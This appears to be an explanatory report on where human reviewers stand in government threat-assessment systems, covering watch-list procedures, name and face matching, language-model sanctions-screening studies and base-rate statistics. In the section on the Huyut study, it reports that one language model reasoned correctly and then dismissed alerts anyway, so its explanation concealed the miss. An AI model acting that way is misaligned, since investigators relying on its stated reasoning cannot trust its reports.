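# Human review of government AI in threat assessment: what to automate and what to leave to people

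## What does threat assessment of people involve, and where can a person stand in it?

Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether a particular person is likely to commit serious violence, terrorism, espionage or a comparable harm. Governments assess travellers, visa applicants, employees who handle secrets, and people whom the public reports to the police. Officials cannot examine everyone, so agencies use software to compare names with watch lists (government lists of people to stop, search, question or monitor when officials encounter them), check records against rules, and calculate risk scores. Each of these can produce an alert, which marks a person for further attention. Nearly every agency that uses such software also states that a reviewer, an official who examines the alert before anyone acts on it, makes the final decision.

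The value of such a statement depends on where in the process the reviewer stands. The United States has published enough about its terrorist watch list for readers to follow a single case from beginning to end.

### One traveller, from booking to appeal

Suppose that Yekaterina Orlova, a fictional US citizen from Ohio, books a flight home from Istanbul. The first stage is data collection, in which her booking gives the screening agencies her name, date of birth and passport number. Software gathers and forwards these details but makes no finding about her. It will then check them against a list that already holds many findings, all made by officials. An agency nominates someone for the list, and staff review the nomination at that agency, then at the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI, and finally at the Threat Screening Center, the FBI-run body that keeps the list. According to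 *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for members of Congress, the standard is generally reasonable suspicion, which means that officials need specific information that makes it reasonable to suspect the person of engaging in terrorism or supporting it, having done so, or intending to do so. Some entries are out of date or wrong.

The next step is identity matching. One person's name can have several versions, as the FBI (2024) noted, and Orlova's first name could appear as Ekaterina, Jekaterina or Katya. Suppose the list holds an Ekaterina Orlova born in the same month. The Center's search software can produce only a potential match. An analyst at the Center then gathers more details, perhaps from other databases, and decides whether the match is positive or negative. Police officers who check a driver's name at a traffic stop can receive the same kind of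 alert. It includes an instruction to call the Center, and the rules in the *Threat Screening Center File* (2026) forbid an arrest or detention based on the record alone. A face search produces a ranked list of candidate photographs. FBI policy treats these as investigative leads, not probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*.

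After the analyst decides that Orlova is not the listed woman, other software may still raise an alert about her because it looks for patterns instead of names. It might apply a rule that flags anyone who buys a one-way ticket on the day of departure after a stay in a certain region, or use a model that combines dozens of such facts into a score. Officials choose the rules and set the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. A reviewer can check whether the facts behind an alert are true if the screen shows the reason for it, but has much less to check if it shows only a score.

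Orlova's alert now joins a queue, and triage determines which cases officials examine first, or at all. Software can rank the queue. The FBI ranks tips from the public this way. The news outlet FedScoop found that a system called "Complaint Lead Value Probability" scores tips to set their priority, though the bureau redacted much of what it released about the system, including a section on scores. If officials never finish the queue, the ranking is the only assessment that tips near the bottom receive.

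Orlova's case ranks high, so an officer takes her aside at the airport for the individual assessment. A machine can assemble her travel history, translate a document or summarise a file. The officer can ask why she was in Istanbul, follow up an odd answer, and learn that she bought the ticket that morning because her father had gone into hospital. The officer lets her go after forty minutes, but she has already missed her connection.

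The decision would have looked different if she had been on the list. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes the consequences of being on each part of it. People on the No Fly List may not board any flight to, from or over the United States. People on the Selectee List face enhanced screening and may have an air marshal on their flight. Permanent residents on other parts of the list may be denied naturalisation or entry to the country. Once officials confirm that a passenger matches someone on the No Fly List, the person at the gate has little left to decide. Officials made the main judgement earlier, when they accepted the nomination to the list.

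The last stage is appeal, where Orlova can complain to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). If officials confirm that screeners mistook her for someone else, the border agency can create a record that stops its software from referring her for extra checks, and the airport security agency can put her on a "Cleared List". Software is well suited to applying this correction, since it can do so every time she travels. GAO counted roughly 20,000 inquiries from citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023, of which 289 concerned the watch list. In 171 of those, officials changed nothing. They removed 88 people from the list, almost a third of the cases, and moved 9 to a less restrictive part of it. The other 21 had never been on it. The figures don't measure the error rate for the list as a whole, because most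 listed people do not know their status and only those who ran into trouble applied. A removal also doesn't always mean the original listing was a mistake, since circumstances change.

### Is it her, is she like them, does she mean harm?

Orlova's case raised three questions that are easy to confuse, partly because they all reach the reviewer as alerts.

Whether she is the listed person is a question of identity, with a definite answer that more data (a fingerprint, a place of birth) will usually settle. Whether she resembles past offenders is a question of statistics, and the answer describes how often a group of people with the same features have turned out to be offenders, compared with others. Whether she intends harm is a question about her own mind and future conduct. No database holds the answer, although conversations, threats and preparations can be evidence of it.

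Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. A positive match proves that the traveller is the person on the list, but the reasons for listing that person may be weak. GAO describes one group of entries, the "watchlist exceptions", for people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have some connection to known or suspected terrorists. An officer who takes a match to mean that the traveller is a terrorist is treating evidence of identity as evidence of intent.

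Programmes can shift in the same way, from checking identity to checking resemblance. CAPPS II, an American airline-screening plan of the early 2000s, was to go beyond checks against a terrorist watch list. As the National Academies recount, it would have applied rules to passengers' details to determine who needed extra screening or should not board, and it also covered criminal threats. This shift changes what a reviewer has to know. An analyst can refute a false match with a date of birth, but suspicion based on resemblance is harder to refute because the traveller may have all the features in question and still be harmless.

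An older dispute concerns how much a person's resemblance to past attackers can reveal about their intent. The Intercept's *48 questions the FBI uses* (2017) described an FBI questionnaire for judging whether someone was a likely terrorist. Karen Greenberg, who directed the Center on National Security at Fordham Law School, objected that the factors behind radicalisation "are so individualized" that algorithms might reveal little about the threat. Her objection rests mainly on the past cases from which any model has to learn. If attackers have little in common, even the much better models built since 2017 would find little more in those cases.

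### In, on and over the loop

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In Orlova's case, the score was a prediction, "refer for questioning" was a recommendation, and the officer's choice to release her was a decision. A search would have been execution, but none took place. An official can stand at different points along this chain.

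With a human in the loop, the system's output has no effect on the person being assessed until a reviewer acts on it. The analyst who confirms or rejects a match is meant to have this role. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect automatically, but an official monitors the system and can step in. For example, software may assign passengers to extra screening while a supervisor watches the assignments and cancels any that look wrong. A human over the loop handles no individual cases, but sets the rules and thresholds and checks the totals: how many alerts the system raised, about whom, and how many proved correct.

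One process can contain all of these, so a single label for the whole often hides what happens at a given step. An officer was in the loop for any search of Orlova's bags, but the alert caused her forty-minute wait with nobody in the loop. When software ranks a queue, nobody is in the loop for the cases that officials never reach. The labels also matter in practice. Just Security found that DHS, in an earlier inventory of its AI, appeared to treat many tools as having no impact on rights if a human reviewed the output.

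Police use of the watch list shows how loosely a person can be in the loop. An officer at the roadside is advised to call the Center but may choose not to. In 12 of GAO's 26 interviews with police and other non-federal bodies in four states, officials said that their officers do not always call when they should. Some officers miss the instruction, which can be hard to spot among other results on the screen, and others do not know what the list is for. The interviews do not support a national estimate. More calls would not be a simple remedy, because Center officials said that a call about every potential match would overload their staff. The Center once had a unit that checked samples of alerts for matching phone calls and contacted the departments that had not called. This was work over the loop, but the unit closed about five years before the audit, partly for lack of resources. The Center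 now does not know how often officers follow the advice.

### Counting the errors

A small invented example can define the few terms needed to check totals. In it, a system screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom are real threats, and raises 40 alerts.

| | Real threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| No alert | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of real threats among everyone screened. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent, far higher than any airport would see. The 32 people with an alert who are no threat are false positives, and the 2 threats without an alert are false negatives. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent. If officials raise the threshold, the system will issue fewer alerts. Some of the 32 will avoid a needless interview, but the system may also miss one or two of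 the 8 real threats it had caught.

What counts as an error depends on the question. Orlova's name match was a false positive because she was not the listed woman. If the listed woman had been at the airport and intended no harm, the same alert would have been correct as to identity but a false positive as to threat. An agency's matching accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous people it finds. Even a reviewer who examines all 40 alerts can discover only the 32 false positives, not the 2 false negatives, because the system raised no alert for those people.

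### How widely US agencies use AI for this

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. DHS listed 238 uses for 2025. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 86 of them as law enforcement, and the department classed 35 of those as "high impact". Customs and Border Protection reported 83 uses in total, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement reported 51, nearly double its 2024 total. According to FedScoop, one new entry is Mobile Fortify, an app that agents at both agencies have used since May 2025 to compare faces and fingerprints with agency records. Biometric Update reported that the FBI's count rose from 19 uses in 2024 to 50 in 2025.

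These numbers are a rough guide at best. An inventory counts systems, so a tool that screens millions of people counts the same as one that a dozen analysts are trying out. Many entries are also unrelated to threat assessment, such as an autonomous underwater vehicle on the DHS law enforcement list. Others are clearly related, including a model that looks for anomalies in passports and software that processes tips.

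The Pentagon applies similar methods to its own workforce. Perez, of the technology outlet MeriTalk, covered a talk by James Shappell, who directs the insider-threat analysis centre at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Shappell's staff are matching the agency's data to two existing tools, WAVR-21 for workplace violence and TRAP-18 for terrorist radicalisation. Both tools use structured professional judgement, in which an assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then reaches an overall view without a formula. Shappell wants to triage risk signals so that a human analyst gets involved sooner. He described a plan and gave no results. If it works as he described, risk factors that an assessor would normally weigh will also help sort the data before an assessor sees the case. In civilian grant-making, Graham (2026) reported in October, in *Meet the agency using AI to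 screen grant applicants*, that the Transportation Department also uses AI to look for links between research applicants and foreign adversaries.

On 27 March 2026, the FBI's public notice *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement* (2026) invited companies to describe, by 10 April, AI products that could automate "time-intensive, repeatable manual tasks" and query outside systems to add to the Center's data. The notice does not mention prediction, but a longer accompanying document includes predictive modelling among the features the FBI wanted, according to Govly's *FBI Threat Screening Center AI-Enabled Solutions RFI* (2026), a summary on a contracting website. The other features were a knowledge base of procedures, search across separate databases, automated reports, plain-language queries and data visualisation. The FBI also wanted the software to cite its sources.

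*Minority Report*, an article in the magazine Reason, quotes the requirement for predictive modelling, under which the system must compare incoming data with existing records "to predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems". The reporter takes this to mean that the Center wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist. But the quoted words cover only predicting where to find more information, which could be no more than a search aid for an analyst working on a known name. The reporter also connects the request with the Trump administration's turn towards domestic dissent, because the FBI cited "National Security Presidential Memorandum 7", the title of a 2025 order on that subject. The reporter concedes, however, that the FBI probably meant a 2017 directive of the same name on sharing watch-list information.

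The reporter's worry still has some basis in the text. The FBI asked for software that analyses "similarity, pattern alignment, and attribute correlation" against existing records, and much the same technique could pick out unlisted people who resemble listed ones. The FBI declined to comment to Reason, and a request for information does not commit it to buying anything. If it does buy such a system, much will depend on whether the software uses similarities to retrieve more records about someone already under review or to suggest new people to review.

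## How does a computer match a name or face against a watch list, and how well?

Whether Yekaterina Orlova is the listed woman has a definite answer, but it can be hard for software to find because records of the same person often disagree. Foreign names can be spelled in several ways, clerks make typing errors, and people change their names when they marry. A program that required identical spelling would miss many listed people, so agencies use programs that measure how similar two records are.

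### Comparing two spellings

The program first converts both names to lower case, strips accents and punctuation, and puts the parts in a standard order, so that "ORLOVA, Yekaterina" and "Yekaterina Orlova" become the same string of letters. If it has the names in their original script, it can also transliterate them all by one scheme. But an American passport shows only Latin letters, and the Russian name Екатерина becomes "Yekaterina" under one scheme and "Ekaterina" under another.

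Comparing every passenger with every list entry would take too long, since two million passengers and a million entries make two trillion pairs. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions*, a US Census Bureau report (Winkler, 2006), describes the usual shortcut, blocking, in which the program compares only pairs that already agree on something, such as surname or birth date. The program never scores a true match that fails this filter.

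Phonetic codes are the oldest way to allow for differences in spelling. Soundex, patented in 1918, keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels, and turns the next three consonants into digits. Similar-sounding consonants share a digit, so "Robert" and "Rupert" both become R163. Soundex follows English pronunciation and relies heavily on the first letter. "Yekaterina" becomes Y236 but "Ekaterina" becomes E236, so a search for identical codes would miss the match between these two transliterations of the same name.

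Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Deleting the Y turns "Yekaterina" into "Ekaterina", so the distance is 1. Dividing that distance by the length of the longer name, 10 letters, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.90.

Jaro-Winkler similarity came out of the Census Bureau's work on matching names. Lankes, Kocher and colleagues (2026), in *Joining Large String Collections with Jaro-Winkler Similarity*, set out the calculation. Two letters match if they are the same and stand in roughly the same place. "Roughly" means that their positions differ by no more than half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. If *m* is the number of matching letters, *a* and *b* are the lengths of the names, and *t* is half the number of matched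 letters that appear in a different order, then:

Jaro = ⅓ × [ *m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m* ]

For Yekaterina and Ekaterina, nine letters match and all are in order, so the result is ⅓ × (9/10 + 9/9 + 9/9), or 0.967. Winkler then added a bonus for names that begin alike, because typists make more mistakes towards the end of a word. If the Jaro score is at least 0.7 and the names share their first *l* letters (counting no more than four), the final score is:

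Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × *l* × (1 − Jaro)

This doesn't raise the score for Orlova's first name, because one spelling starts with Y and the other with E. Her surname and its masculine form, Orlov, share their first four letters, which raises their score from 0.944 to 0.967.

The table compares "Yekaterina" (Soundex Y236) with four names a watch list might contain. Katya is a common short form of Yekaterina, and Martina is a different name.

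| Name on the list | Soundex | Edits needed | Edit similarity | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekaterina | E236 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.967 |
| Jekaterina | J236 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.933 |
| Katya | K300 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.567 |
| Martina | M635 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.763 |

Lankes and colleagues give 0.85 as a Jaro-Winkler threshold that matters in practice. At that setting, Ekaterina and Jekaterina both produce alerts. Raising the threshold to 0.95 misses Jekaterina, a spelling of the same name. Martina, a different name, scores well above Katya, so a threshold low enough to catch Katya would also flag Martina. No single threshold therefore handles all four names correctly. To catch nicknames, a system needs a table of known short forms, which someone has to compile for each language.

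### Adding the birth date

A name score treats a rare name and a common one alike. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter dealt with this in 1969 by asking how much each piece of agreement is worth as evidence. Winkler gives their central ratio, which in words is:

R = probability of this pattern if the records are the same person ÷ probability of this pattern if they are different people

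The program takes the logarithm of each ratio as a weight, then adds the weights for name, birth date and other fields. This assumes that the fields are independent, which is only roughly true, since names go in and out of fashion and are therefore linked to birth dates. A rare name has a high weight because strangers seldom share it. Winkler points out that the surname Martinez would count for more in Minneapolis than in Los Angeles.

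To use invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of true matches have names as similar as Orlova's and the listed woman's, while only 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people do. The ratio is 90,000, and its logarithm to base 2, 16.5, is the pair's score on the name alone. Birth dates raise or lower that score as follows.

| Birth dates on the two records | Share of true matches | Share of different people | Weight | Total with name |
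|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 95% | 0.004% | +14.5 | 31.0 |
| Same month and year, different day | 2% | 0.12% | +4.1 | 20.5 |
| Any other difference | 3% | 99.876% | −5.1 | 11.4 |

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. The program treats pairs that score above the upper one as matches, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. They proved that, for any chosen limits on false matches and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for clerks to review. Suppose the thresholds are 28 and 15. Orlova's name alone would send her case to an analyst. She was born in the same month as the listed woman, so her total is 20.5 and the case still goes to an analyst. If their birth dates were years apart, her total would drop to 11.4 and the program would clear her without review.

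Raising the lower threshold to 22 would clear Orlova automatically, but it would also clear the real listed woman if a clerk had once typed the wrong day of her birth. Lowering it to 10 would send an analyst every woman with a similar name, whatever her age. Agencies care so much about birth dates because they screen so many people. With two million passengers a day, matching on the name alone would produce about 20 false alerts daily for this one list entry. Using birth dates and setting the lower threshold at 15 would reduce that to about one every 40 days, but the program would dismiss the 3 per cent of true matches whose recorded dates differ by more than the day.

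Real names show the same effect. Winkler (2005) observes that a large file may hold more than 30,000 people called John Smith but only about 1.5 with any given date of birth. But he also warns that if 5 per cent of entries in each field contain typing errors, a fast search that compares character by character can miss 20 per cent of true matches, even among people with uncommon names.

American airline screening took this step between 2009 and 2010. Airlines themselves had previously compared passengers with the government's lists, largely by name. Under the Secure Flight programme, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the comparison and required each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender. In its 2008 rule for the programme, DHS explained that the extra details would reduce false matches, and that gender helps because many transliterated names do not reveal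 it. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, a clear difference in gender counts heavily against a match, but agreement adds very little because half of all strangers share a traveller's gender.

### Do language models do it better?

Terrorist watch lists are secret, so it is difficult to independently test the software that searches them. Lists of people and companies under financial sanctions are public, and banks must check customers against them in much the same way. The US Treasury's search tool for its sanctions list uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic code, according to Allen and Hatfield (2025). Their Federal Reserve staff study, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared this kind of "fuzzy matching" with large language models.

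Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the Treasury's lists. They paired each with an identical string, an unrelated one, a variant that meant the same ("Int'l" for "International"), and a near miss that meant something else, making 2,756 pairs. Four large models, four smaller ones and the fuzzy methods rated each pair from 0 to 100. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the large models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11 per cent more of the true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80 per cent and found as many true matches as the large ones. Moving the threshold hardly affected the models, because most of their ratings were close to 0 or 100. The fuzzy methods gave similar scores to true variants and near misses, so a stricter threshold removed both.

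The models took about 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while fuzzy matching took 7 milliseconds. When Allen and Hatfield used fuzzy matching to settle the easy pairs and sent only the doubtful ones to the models, the time fell to 99 seconds with no loss of accuracy, and to 49 seconds with the fastest large model. They say the cost of running the models is an obstacle for high-volume payments but give no dollar figure.

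The study tested no personal names, which is a serious gap for watch lists. Allen and Hatfield left them out because the lists contain so many phonetic transliterations, the same difficulty as in Orlova's case. All ten countries in the study also use the Latin alphabet, and GPT-4o helped write the variants, so the pairs may have been tidier than real records.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used real records, including 284,808 pairs that analysts had already labelled as the same person or different people. Names can be misleading. For example, Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood. The rule-based matcher scored them at 0.98 out of 1 as a match, but their national identity numbers and fathers' names showed that they were different men.

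Across a sample of the whole collection, which also covers companies, ships and political posts, that rule-based matcher reached an F1 score of 91.3 per cent, and GPT-4o reached 99.0 per cent. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true matches that a system finds. A third of the pairs were true matches that followed automatically from other decisions, which raised every system's score, and a program that always answered "same" would have scored 87 per cent. The separate error rates are more useful for security work. The matcher wrongly joined 14.1 per cent of pairs and missed 0.4 per cent, while GPT-4o wrongly joined 0.9 per cent and missed 0.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, missed 6.1 per cent. Switching to a language model would have saved analysts a great deal of work, but GPT-4o would have missed slightly more true matches and Claude Opus 4.5 considerably more. Smith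 and colleagues had set the rules to catch almost every true match. They traced the models' errors mostly to names in different scripts and to small slips in dates or identity numbers.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the most recent test and the closest to a watch-list check. It used 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists to create 12,200 artificial bank customers. Some customers were listed people with altered names or slightly altered birth dates, and others were namesakes, people with similar surnames, or unrelated people. A fuzzy search with a threshold of 85 out of 100 raised the alerts. Three language models, small enough for a bank to run on its own machines, then applied a written policy to decide which alerts a human investigator should see.

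The fuzzy search did most of its harm by missing listed people before their cases reached any model. It found every listed person whose name matched exactly or differed only in word order, and 99 per cent of those whose names had typing errors. It found 90.5 per cent of people whose Cyrillic names had Turkish spellings, but only 69 per cent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a second search, which represents each name as a list of numbers and looks for the nearest ones, raised the last two figures to 96 and 74 per cent. About a quarter of the listed people in the Arabic-origin group still raised no alert, so no analyst could have caught the mistake.

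When an alert did arise, a fixed rule that checked birth dates sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9, mainly because they could tell that two similar surnames were different. But the models also dismissed some listed people. All three passed a safety test that Huyut had registered in advance, but he then found that 21 of the test customers had birth dates that really did conflict with the list. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, while the models missed 1.6 to 2.2 per cent and failed the test.

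The models failed in different ways. One treated trivial date differences as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Another classified reordered or mistyped names as different names. The third usually gave a correct analysis and then dismissed the alert anyway, so an investigator who read only its explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Huyut concludes that a fixed rule should compare the dates and that a model should at most judge the name, but did not test that combination. The models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones might do better. A stronger model would not improve the date comparison, though, because ordinary code already does it without error.

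### Searching for a face

A passport gate does one-to-one face matching, comparing the traveller with the photograph in the passport. Watch-list screening needs a one-to-many search, which compares one photograph with every face on the list. The software finds the face in the picture, uses a neural network to turn it into a long list of numbers called a template, and ranks the stored templates by how close they are to the new one.

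The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes investigation from identification. In an investigation the threshold is zero, so the system always returns a set number of candidates, even if the person is not on the list, and somebody has to examine those candidates. In identification the system returns only candidates above a threshold, and often returns none. An airport that screens thousands of people an hour needs identification, while a detective with one photograph may prefer investigation. Measuring how well people check the proposed faces requires experiments on reviewers.

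Long lists produce more false matches because every extra face is another chance for a coincidence. If *f* is the chance that two different people score above the threshold, and the list holds *N* people, the chance that an unlisted traveller matches at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose *f* is 1 in 10 million. With 10,000 people on the list, about 1 in 1,000 unlisted travellers will match somebody. With a million people the figure is about 1 in 10, and with 12 million it is 7 in 10. To return to 1 in 1,000 with the longest list, the agency would have to raise the threshold until *f* was about 1 in 12 billion, and the system would then miss more listed people whose photographs were old or poor. The formula is a simplification because it treats each comparison as independent, although relatives and twins resemble each other, and because some developers adjust their scores for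 the size of the list. NIST also finds that list size affects accuracy in its current tests of iris recognition.

The best systems are nevertheless very accurate on good pictures. In NIST's 2018 tests, which used 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people, the most accurate algorithms failed to find the right person in fewer than 0.2 per cent of searches. Software has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one of a list of 12 million people. In searches of visa photographs against border photographs, it reported over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry. The company was reporting its own results, and it gave rankings and a relative gain instead of error rates. The tests it cited also used photographs that officials took for identification, which are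 easier to match than a frame from a ceiling camera.

### A correct match to a wrong entry

None of these measurements tests whether the matched person should be on the list.

To add someone to the US terrorist watch list, an agency has to supply evidence that meets the reasonable-suspicion standard and enough identifying details to make matching possible. Officials can fail at both. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed 216 FBI terrorism investigations and found that in 15 per cent of them agents had not nominated people whom FBI policy required them to list. The FBI had been late to remove the person in 72 per cent of the closed cases in the review. These figures are old, but better matching cannot fix such errors, because an algorithm can't find people whom agents forgot to nominate and will keep matching people they forgot to remove.

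More recent audits provide fewer figures. The public version of GAO's 2025 report omits details that agencies considered sensitive, but it quotes guidance in which the agencies accept that the list contains errors and make correcting them one purpose of the appeals process. When police officers fail to make the calls described in GAO's 2026 audit, this also affects the quality of the list, because the FBI uses reports of encounters in its intelligence work. Missing reports "may limit the usefulness" of the list for investigations, according to the audit as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). An officer who calls can also pass on a birth date or address that would help the next analyst tell two people apart.

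A watch list match can be correct and still lead to the wrong result if the entry itself is a mistake. In January 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport to fly home. Airline staff found her on the No Fly List, and police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. The match was correct, but Judge William Alsup, who ruled on her lawsuit in 2014, found that an FBI agent had nominated her to the No Fly List by mistake in November 2004. The nomination form asked him to mark the lists she should not be on, and he filled it in as though it asked which lists she should be on. He learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him in 2013. By the time of the trial, the government conceded that she was no threat to national security.

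The error in Ibrahim's case was in a form, so no match threshold would have helped her, and a more accurate matcher would have stopped her more reliably. An airline employee or police officer could not have found the error either, because neither could see the form. The reviewer of the nomination was best placed to catch it, provided they compared the boxes on the form with the agent's reasons for filling it in.

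Ibrahim was listed because of a clerical error. Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, questioned deliberate listings in expert evidence he gave in 2015 for several Americans challenging their place on the No Fly List. He argued that researchers had found no set of traits or behaviours that reliably separates people who will commit political violence from the far larger number who share their opinions and contacts. To find one, researchers would have to study both groups, but most accounts of radicalisation work backwards from people who turned violent. Sageman added that the government had produced no evidence that it had tested how often its predictions were right.

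The Justice Department replied that its officials judged each person from specific intelligence rather than applying a statistical model. It said they were experienced in such judgements and had to act before an attack, and it asked the courts to defer to their expertise. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the criteria and procedures for listing those plaintiffs, without deciding how accurate the predictions were.

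The government's reply is persuasive in individual cases. A report that someone has asked a bomb-maker for instructions is much stronger evidence than a profile, and Sageman's general argument does not show that a listing based on such a report is unfounded. But the reply explains how officials make their predictions without establishing how often those predictions come true, which was the issue Sageman raised. Experience improves judgement mainly when people learn whether they were right, and officials who keep someone off a plane seldom find out what that person would have done.

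### What the analyst checks

Huyut's bank policy sets out the usual order of work for an analyst resolving a possible match. The analyst first compares the birth date with every date in the list entry, because an entry may hold several dates or only a year. A swapped day and month, or a year that is off by one, does not count as a conflict. The analyst then checks whether the name is really different from every name and alias in the entry, or only has another spelling, another order, or a missing part. A different nationality is not enough to clear someone. If neither the date nor the name clearly rules the person out, the analyst sends the case to a more senior investigator.

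After that, the best evidence is information the program did not have. A passport number, a place of birth, a father's name or a photograph can settle in a minute a match that comparing two spellings cannot. The Khalid Mehmood records show this, and so does the history of the census. Winkler reports that in 1990 automated matching reduced the work on one large census check from an estimated 3,000 people for three months to 200 people for six weeks. The bureau still needed those 200 people because some forms lacked a first name and an age, and they had to find the missing facts, sometimes by visiting homes.

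Where the records are already complete, a second look by a person may add nothing. Winkler cites a 1975 study in which a computer working alone on good-quality lists of people often found duplicates more accurately than a computer and trained clerks together. The computer could calculate how rare each name was across the whole file, which a clerk could only guess. But his report also describes two records that this kind of calculation would fail to match, because the names, addresses and ages all differ. One is for Gillian Jones, 24, of Reading Avenue, and the other is for "Jilliam Brown", 43, of Norcross Boulevard. A person might work out that they were the same woman if they knew that the first record was for a medical student twenty years earlier and the second came from a list of doctors who had attended the same university.

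An analyst's time is therefore better spent finding another identifier than scoring the same fields again. If the listed woman was born in Kazan and Orlova in Cleveland, for example, the analyst can reject the match and record why, so that the next analyst doesn't have to start over. Supervisors also need to look at cases that no analyst saw. Huyut recommends that people check a sample of the alerts that the software dismissed. Analysts already review the alerts it forwards, so they can clear an innocent customer, but without this check no one would review a listed person's alert that the software had dismissed.

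## Why do most alerts point at people who are no threat?

Most people who set off an alert are harmless, even when the software makes few mistakes, because threats are rare among the people it screens. The invented system that screened 1,000 people flagged about 3 per cent of the harmless ones, and its precision, the share of flagged people who were threats, was 20 per cent. A much better system can have far lower precision if threats are rarer.

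### Working out precision

Precision depends on the base rate, *p*, and on two rates that describe the system. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real threats that trigger an alert. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless people who trigger one.

If the system screens *N* people, *N* × *p* of them are threats, and it raises correct alerts about *N* × *p* × *d*. The remaining *N* × (1 − *p*) are harmless, and it raises false alerts about *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*. When the correct alerts are divided by all the alerts, *N* cancels out, which leaves:

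Precision = (*p* × *d*) ÷ [ *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* ]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose 10 million travellers include 100 real threats, and the system detects 99 per cent of threats and flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless people. It correctly flags 99 threats, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless travellers. Just under 1 per cent of its alerts, 99 out of about 10,099, therefore point at real threats.

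Such an alert is still informative, because it raises the chance that a given traveller is a threat from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. But an officer who acts on the alert alone will stop about a hundred harmless people for each threat. The system's overall accuracy of 99.9 per cent does not show this problem, and a program that never raised an alert would be even more accurate, at about 99.999 per cent.

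Reducing the false positive rate changes the result a great deal:

| False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Cutting the false positive rate tenfold still leaves ten false alerts for each correct one. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, here 1 in 100,000. Catching every threat would hardly help, because it would add only one correct alert to the 99.

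### What European reviewers reject

The European Union has published figures for a real system of this kind. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking records to a national Passenger Information Unit. Software compares the records with police databases and with patterns that officials chose in advance, and a person must check every result before the unit passes it to another authority. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11 per cent. Reviewers therefore rejected 81 per cent of the flagged passengers. In 2018, the software flagged 0.25 per cent and the units passed on 0.04 per cent, a rejection rate of 84 per cent.

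The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) relied on this document in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), its ruling on the directive. The court said that "at least five out of six" matches (83 per cent) proved incorrect in both years. That fits the 2018 figure but slightly overstates the 2019 one, even allowing for rounding.

Even a small percentage of air passengers is a large number of people. In a letter to the Commission, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers. It calculated that about 5.5 million people would be flagged in a year, with 4.4 million of them rejected on review and 1 million passed on. It blamed poor data for many of the rejections. Airlines collect booking records to sell seats, and the records often lack a birth date. The EDPB described the resulting matches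 as false "or at least unverifiable", so reviewers may also have rejected some correct matches that they could not confirm.

Germany has published newer figures in answers to members of parliament. The Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) covers 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers each time they flew. Checking passenger data against databases produced 242,427 cases, and checking it against patterns produced another 4,615. Reviewers forwarded 100,406 of these cases and so rejected 59 per cent. The government's previous answer, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), gives figures for 2024 that imply a rejection rate of 58 per cent.

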